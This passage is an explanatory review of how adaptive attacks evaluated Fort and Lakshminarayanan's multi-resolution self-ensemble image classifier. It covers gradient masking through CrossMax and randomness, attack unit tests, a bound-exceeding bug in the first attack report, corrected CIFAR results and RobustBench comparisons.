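
The size of the gap fits this explanation. Combining several networks should make the prediction less sensitive to noise, and the ensembles of three networks have smaller gaps than the single-network models on each dataset, with or without adversarial training. The gap is only three points for the ensemble of three self-ensembles on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training.

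| Model | CIFAR-10: left after both attacks | CIFAR-10: headline | CIFAR-100: left after both attacks | CIFAR-100: headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multi-resolution network | 21.88% | 41.44% | 13.28% | 25.00% |
| Self-ensemble | 43.75% | 53.12% | 30.08% | 46.29% |
| Three checkpoints | 59.38% | 67.97% | 37.50% | 47.66% |
| Three self-ensembles | 68.75% | 71.88% | 37.32% | 48.16% |
| Three self-ensembles, adversarially trained | 72.65% | 78.13% | 43.04% | 51.28% |

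The running count understates the robustness of a noisy model. Suppose a model classifies every image correctly on 90% of draws, and neither of the two attacks has any effect. A fresh classification gives 90% accuracy, but the running count requires each image to be right before the attacks and after each one, so only $0.9^3$, or 73%, survive.

The fresh classification overstates robustness in other ways. If the network happens to misclassify an image after the first attack, the image counts as fooled and the second attack skips it. The network then classifies the image again with only the first attack's changes, and often gets it right. Zhang and colleagues point out that Fort and Lakshminarayanan also did not attack images that the network misclassified at the start, although a noisy model may well classify them correctly the next time. On CIFAR-100 these are about a third of the images.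 Zhang and colleagues attacked every image in their own AutoAttack run, and their scores were no lower than Fort and Lakshminarayanan's, so leaving these images out probably did not matter much for the self-ensemble.

The choice of count changes some of the comparisons. By the running count, checkpoints lead layers by seven points on CIFAR-100 instead of one, though with these samples that is still only about one and a half standard errors. Three self-ensembles lead the checkpoints by nine points on CIFAR-10 but have no lead on CIFAR-100. The ResNet18's advantage over the ResNet152 self-ensemble almost disappears, at 44.53% against 43.75%. Only the checkpoints' lead over layers on CIFAR-10 is about the same by both counts.

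### Comparison with the leaderboard

Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared their models with the best adversarially trained models on RobustBench, whose accuracy under attack was 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. By their headline figures, an ensemble of three self-ensembles ranked third on CIFAR-10 and led by about five points on CIFAR-100. With light adversarial training, it led by about four points on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100. They took the larger lead on CIFAR-100 as a sign that the method is more useful on harder datasets.

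These comparisons use a fresh classification for noisy models but a running count for deterministic ones. By the running count, the three self-ensembles without adversarial training are five points behind the leader on both datasets. With adversarial training, they are one point behind on CIFAR-10 and less than half a point ahead on CIFAR-100, and the trend towards harder datasets disappears. Because the running count underestimates their robustness, their AutoAttack scores do not establish whether these models were ahead of, level with or behind the leaderboard. The four-point lead on CIFAR-10 would be doubtful anyway, because it is only slightly larger than its standard error.

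The leaders also classified unaltered images more accurately, scoring 93.68% on CIFAR-10 and 75.22% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.20% and 67.71% for the three self-ensembles. The leaders trained on 300 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10 and 50 million for CIFAR-100, while the self-ensembles used only the CIFAR training images and an ImageNet-trained starting point. That the ensembles need less data and training is therefore a better argument for them than their accuracy.

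In April 2026 the same two models were still first on the RobustBench leaderboard, and a later attack had lowered the CIFAR-100 leader's score only from 42.67% to 42.66%. MeanSparse has a higher AutoAttack score on CIFAR-100, 44.78%, but ranks second because an adaptive attack reduced its score to 42.25%. Bunzel reports a robust accuracy of 44.78% for CIFAR-100, which matches MeanSparse's score before the adaptive attack. No multi-resolution self-ensemble appears on either the CIFAR-10 or the CIFAR-100 list, because RobustBench does not allow randomness.

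The lists do include a few ensembles of separate networks, which work quite differently from Fort and Lakshminarayanan's. MixedNUTS, third on CIFAR-100, combines a ResNet-152 with an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 and has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. The leader, a single adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16, has 75.22% and 42.66%. MixedNUTS is therefore more accurate on clean images but slightly less robust than the leader, and its robustness comes from the adversarially trained member. An ensemble of three adversarially trained ResNet-50s is 71st on the CIFAR-10 list, with 51.56% robust accuracy.

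Deterministic models can also lose several points of accuracy to attacks designed for them. One CIFAR-10 entry, whose network is partly built around a differential equation, fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% under an attack that used images made to fool a related model. This 7-point drop is the largest such correction among the first 20 entries, but it is much smaller than the 51 points the self-ensemble lost to Zhang and colleagues' attacks.

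## Gradient masking and what adaptive attacks found

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) titled their first report on the self-ensemble *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, after the defect they held responsible for its high scores. *Gradient masking* makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby. The crudest example is the network whose logits were all multiplied by 100. PGD fails on it, so its score looks the same as a robust network's. Designers seldom intend gradient masking. In the self-ensemble, it probably comes from the random changes to the input and from the steps of CrossMax that take a maximum or sort the scores.

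### Random inputs and averaged gradients

The self-ensemble adds noise and a random shift to each of its four versions of the image, so every forward pass computes a slightly different function of the pixels. If the shifts are whole pixels, up to three in each direction, each version has 49 possible positions and the four together have nearly six million combinations. A single gradient shows the attacker how to fool the model under one combination of shifts and one draw of noise, but the model draws new shifts and noise before the attacker's next step.

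PGD is sensitive to this because it keeps only the sign of the gradient at each colour value. Suppose that the random part of the gradient there is normally distributed and typically five times as large as the part common to all draws. A single gradient then has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 25 gradients raises this to 84%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%.

Averaging of this kind is called *expectation over transformation*, a technique that Zhang and colleagues take from earlier research by Athalye and colleagues. The attacker looks for a change that raises the average loss over the model's random draws $r$:

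$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y; r)\big]$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at every step the attacker runs the model $n$ times and uses

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y; r_j)$$

This multiplies the cost of the attack by $n$. (A long run of small steps also averages out some of the noise, so plain PGD is not helpless against a random model.)

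For the final tests in their original evaluation, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over several draws at each step to account for randomness, but the scores still came out far too high. Either the attack needed many more draws, or the randomness was not the main obstacle.

### Gradients through CrossMax

A class's CrossMax score depends on only two layers, the most favourable and the $k$-th most favourable. With 54 layers, the gradient of that score therefore contains no information about the other 52, including any that are about to change their prediction. The most favourable layer's value is also subtracted, so the gradient may push that layer the wrong way, as in the dog photograph example.

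The correct class is even harder to attack, because its score has no gradient while at least $k$ layers rank it first. With $k = 3$, this remains true until 52 of the 54 layers have stopped ranking it first. Until then, the attacker can make progress only by raising the score of a wrong class.

Random noise makes this worse because the layers in first and $k$-th place may change with every draw, so successive gradients can depend on different layers. Averaging over many draws includes more layers, but each gradient still has a minus sign on the most favourable layer.

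This is why Zhang and colleagues searched for adversarial examples on a version of the defence that averages the layers' logits, where every layer contributes to every gradient. They used CrossMax only to test the resulting images. An image counts against the defence only if the complete defence misclassifies it, so if the averaged version is a poor substitute, the test could overstate the defence's robustness but not understate it.

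Fort and Lakshminarayanan had already attacked an averaged version in their ablation, but they did not report testing the resulting images on CrossMax. That would have been a much better test for masking than the ablation itself and would have taken almost no extra work.

### Testing the attack instead of the defence

If an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is too weak. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) introduced a way to check whether the attack is too weak without inventing a stronger one. They slightly modify a copy of the defended model so that it has known adversarial examples, then see whether the original attack finds them. They compare this to a unit test in software, which checks one component on a case with a known answer.

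For a network that ends in a linear layer, the test goes as follows:

1. Take a test image and draw random points around it, some well inside the permitted region and others exactly on its edge.
2. Run all of them through the network and record the features that reach its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has only two classes, and train it to separate the inner points, including the original image, from the points on the edge.
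4. If it separates them perfectly, every point on the edge is now an adversarial example. Otherwise, skip the image.
5. Run the original attack on the modified network.

Everything before the last layer stays the same, so whatever hindered the attack there will still hinder it. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones, because very large or very small logits can make an attack fail. To check the test's difficulty, they sample about as many random points as the attack tries. If random guessing also succeeds, the test is too easy to prove much.

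They compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. An error in line 9 makes the proof worthless, but the theorem may still be true. Similarly, an attack that fails the unit test gives no reason to believe in the defence, but it doesn't show that the defence is weak. An attack that passes may still not be strong enough, since planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones.

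Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Other researchers had already defeated nine of those 11 defences. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious faults in the evaluations of the other two and defeated both with stronger attacks.

Zhang and colleagues found that the self-ensemble's original evaluation passed such a test only 60% of the time. If an attack found adversarial examples for only 60% of images on a model with no robustness, the model's measured robust accuracy would be 40%, close to the 48% that the self-ensemble scored on CIFAR-100. The 60% can't be used to correct the self-ensemble's score, because planted adversarial examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The self-ensemble also has no single linear layer at the end, so the test has to imitate whatever mechanism makes the decision.

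### The first report and the error in it

In November 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that their attacks left the self-ensemble with 4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. These figures were wrong because the attacks had exceeded the bound.

Fort discovered this when he tried to reproduce the result with his own code, which kept track of the size of each change, and got inconsistent numbers. He then read the attackers' code. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and each round correctly limited the change to 8/255. But it measured the change from the image at the start of that round, which already contained the changes from all the rounds before. If $x^{(n)}$ is the image after $n$ rounds, the code guaranteed only that

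$$\|x^{(n)} - x^{(n-1)}\|_\infty \le \frac{8}{255}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \|x^{(n)} - x\|_\infty \le \frac{8n}{255}$$

After 20 rounds, a colour value could have moved by 160 steps out of 255. When Fort ran the code, the change reached about 15.8 steps after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four, and one image he printed had visibly changed, by about 83 steps. He puts the changes at up to 20 times the permitted size, while the attackers' corrected report puts them at ten times. By either figure, the 4% and 1% results do not measure robustness at 8/255.

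Jie Zhang, the first author, agreed with Fort's diagnosis by email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later. Comparing each finished image with its original would have exposed the error. The mistake is evidently easy to make, since Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini, another author, had helped write much of the field's advice on how to test defences.

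In his January 2025 note, Fort also objected that the attackers had chosen a weak model, the one from the public demonstration code. He attacked a self-ensemble with all 54 layers himself, keeping the perturbations within the bound, and measured a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, which he called preliminary. The note doesn't give the number of images or describe the attack in detail, and attacks by a defence's inventor tend to leave a higher robust accuracy than attacks by other people.

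Under AutoAttack, the paper's own test, the attackers' self-ensemble scored at least as high as Fort and Lakshminarayanan's on both datasets. This weakens the objection that the attackers' model was much worse than the original.

### The corrected results

The corrected report came out in February 2025 under a new title, with a separate evaluation by Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who became co-authors. Croce and Hein had created AutoAttack, the suite that the defence's claims were based on. All figures below are for 100 test images and a bound of 8/255.

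| Attack on the self-ensemble | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD through CrossMax | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version that averages the layers, with the images then tried on CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| The best result of either team for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

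Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, which is odd because AutoAttack contains two improved versions of PGD. This is possibly because the improved versions adjust their step size according to whether the loss has risen, and restart from the best point found so far. If the loss is random, that point may look best only by chance. Yu and colleagues had already warned that standard attacks cannot reliably evaluate ensemble defences, though the ensembles they tested were not random.

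Attacking the averaged version instead of CrossMax lowered accuracy by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. Averaging gradients lowered it by another five and three points, respectively. Each row builds on the one before, and averaging gradients might have had a larger effect if it had come first, so these figures don't establish that CrossMax caused most of the masking. But the attack through CrossMax clearly missed many adversarial examples.

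Further tuning of the attacks lowered the CIFAR-10 score by 16 points, so the score depended heavily on the attackers' effort and skill, and more effort might lower it again. However, the two teams worked separately, and adding the second team's attacks lowered the first team's best results by less than half a point. This is some evidence that attacks of this general type would not lower the score much further.

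On these numbers, Fort was right that the defence keeps some robustness when attackers stay within the bound. Ordinary networks have 0.0% at 8/255, while the self-ensemble kept 10.9% and 13.6%. With 100 images, the standard error is a little over three points, so the true figures under these attacks are unlikely to be near zero. Fort's own figure of more than 20% is also compatible with the table, since he tested a different model and his figure is close to what remained on CIFAR-100 before the attack's last round of tuning.

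The remaining robustness is still small. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2017 is about four times as robust on CIFAR-10, and the leading entry on the CIFAR-100 list is about three times as robust on that dataset.

### Layers that fail together

The attack on the averaged version is close to the joint search missing from the single-layer experiments, because it looks for one change within the bound that fools many layers at once.

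Images made by attacking the layer average fooled CrossMax more often than images made by attacking CrossMax directly. The attack on the average must therefore have affected several layers at the same time. An average is easy to fool through a single layer with an extreme logit, but CrossMax is designed to ignore one extreme layer, so images that worked that way would have done it little harm.

After tuning, only about one CIFAR-10 image in nine was still classified correctly. In most cases, then, a single change within 8/255 can fool enough layers at once, and an attacker can find it by ordinary gradient methods. This is compatible with the poor transfer between layers that Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured, which means that a change built for one layer usually doesn't fool the others. An attacker who knows the defence can build a change for all the layers together, which usually fools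 enough of them, so poor transfer doesn't matter for robustness against that attacker.

An attack may need to fool only a few layers, since with $k = 3$ a wrong class needs only three to tie with the correct one. If many of the attacks succeeded while most layers were still right, the combining rule would partly explain the failures, and a rule that required more layers to fail might do better. Counting the fooled probes on each image where the attack succeeded would be an easy way to check this.

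(The single-layer experiments used networks without the multi-resolution input, so they were not measurements of the same model. It is possible that the layers of the attacked self-ensemble were less decorrelated to begin with.)

### Attacks that look meaningful

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also believed in their defence because attacks on it produced changes that a person could recognise, whereas attacks on ordinary networks look like faint noise. They ran an attack for 400 steps, with changes to colour values of up to 128/255 allowed. It split a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle, and it turned a white cloud into the snow on a mountain. Starting from plain grey, the same procedure produced recognisable pictures of the target class.

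They proposed the *Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis*, that a model whose adversarial attacks typically look meaningful to people will also be robust. The idea has some appeal, because if the only way to make a network classify an image as a mountain is to draw one, the network presumably uses the same features as a person. Ganz and colleagues, among others, had also studied the connection between meaningful gradients and robustness. Even *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* concedes that these images were perhaps more convincing than the test scores.

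Yet the hypothesis generalises from the few changes that one search procedure finds to all permitted changes. Gradient steps turned a photograph of a pear into a picture of two apples, but some meaningless pattern nearby might have changed the model's prediction just as well. The changes were also 16 times the usual bound, and a model can behave sensibly over that distance and still have adversarial examples within 8/255.

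The model's design gives a simpler explanation of the pictures. The gradient through the 4 by 4 copy of the image pushes whole blocks of pixels in the same direction, and random shifts blur it further. An attack that follows this gradient will tend to produce broad patches and outlines, whether or not the network is also vulnerable to fine noise.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiments support this explanation, although they present them as a useful by-product. They took CLIP, an ordinary model that matches images with text, and optimised an image to match a description of the University of Cambridge. Changing the pixels directly gave pure noise. Adding random noise during the optimisation produced hints of structure, and adding random shifts as well produced the shapes of buildings. When they also expressed the change as a sum of patterns at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, they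 got a complete picture. A similar procedure against seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers produced images that GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced identified correctly in all eight cases.

None of those models is robust. The noise, shifts and coarse resolutions made the attacks look meaningful, and the self-ensemble builds all three into its input, so even a plain gradient attack has to pass through them. CLIP is not strictly a counterexample to the hypothesis, because *typical* attacks on it look like noise. But it does show that an attack's appearance depends on how the attacker searches, so a model can be changed to make attacks on it look more meaningful without becoming much harder to fool.

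Fort and Lakshminarayanan generated pictures of an apple and a girl from three CIFAR-100 models. Their multi-resolution network produced clear images, the leading adversarially trained model produced only suggestive patterns, and an ordinary network produced noise. If the hypothesis were right, the multi-resolution network should be the most robust of the three. But under AutoAttack, a single multi-resolution network scored 25%, while the adversarially trained model scored 42.67%.

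Zhang and colleagues cite as a precedent *ME-Net* (2019), a defence by Yang and colleagues whose supporting evidence had also looked strong. ME-Net discards a random share of an image's pixels and fills them in with *matrix estimation*, a family of methods for recovering a grid of numbers from an incomplete or noisy copy. Yang and colleagues hoped this would destroy the attacker's carefully arranged pattern. The network trained on ten random versions of each image and used one for each prediction.

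ME-Net's inventors tested it against an adaptive attack that replaced the reconstruction step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, suggested combining that attack with averaging over the defence's randomness, since the combination had already defeated several defences that preprocess the image. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues overcame ME-Net and 12 other defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They chose ME-Net because its evaluation had been thorough and had reached a different conclusion from the attacks on similar defences.

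Fort has since reported that when properly bounded attacks fool a strong self-ensemble, the changes often affect people in the same way. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed the audience two successfully attacked images and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most of the audience took an attacked house for a road, as the model did, and an attacked sea for a mountain. He argues that if a permitted change alters what the picture shows, it is unfair to count the model's new answer as an error.

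He has a point about the benchmark. Nobody has checked that every change of 8/255 to a 32 by 32 photograph leaves its content intact, and some of these photographs are already hard to recognise. But two images and a short list of answers are weak evidence. People who have to choose between "house" and "road" for a blurry picture might also disagree about the unaltered version, and the note doesn't include that comparison.

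The effect also cannot account for most of the self-ensemble's failures, at least on CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained model classifies 73.71% of those images correctly after every attack tried on it at the same bound, so the original class seems to remain recognisable in most of them. Fort's explanation could account for more of the failures on CIFAR-100, where the best figure is 42.66%. A proper test would show people attacked and unaltered images in random order, without telling them which is which, and count how often the attack changes their answer.

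### Versions without an adaptive test

Every attack in the table targeted the same kind of model, a single self-ensemble without adversarial training. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on the three checkpoints, the three combined self-ensembles or any of the adversarially trained versions. Fort does not seem to have followed up his preliminary figure for the 54-layer model either. A separate public reproduction of the self-ensemble describes its training but mentions no adaptive attack.

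The method would extend easily to three self-ensembles. An attacker could average the logits of all the layers in all three networks, follow the gradient of that average over many random draws, and try the resulting images on the full model with CrossMax. Each step would take about three times as much computation as before. Attacking the checkpoints would be simpler still, because there are only three sets of logits to average.

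The adversarially trained versions would probably hold up better, because robustness from adversarial training does not depend on hiding gradients. It is unknown how much of the gain from adding layers and further networks would survive, since that gain relies on CrossMax and has been measured only with AutoAttack.
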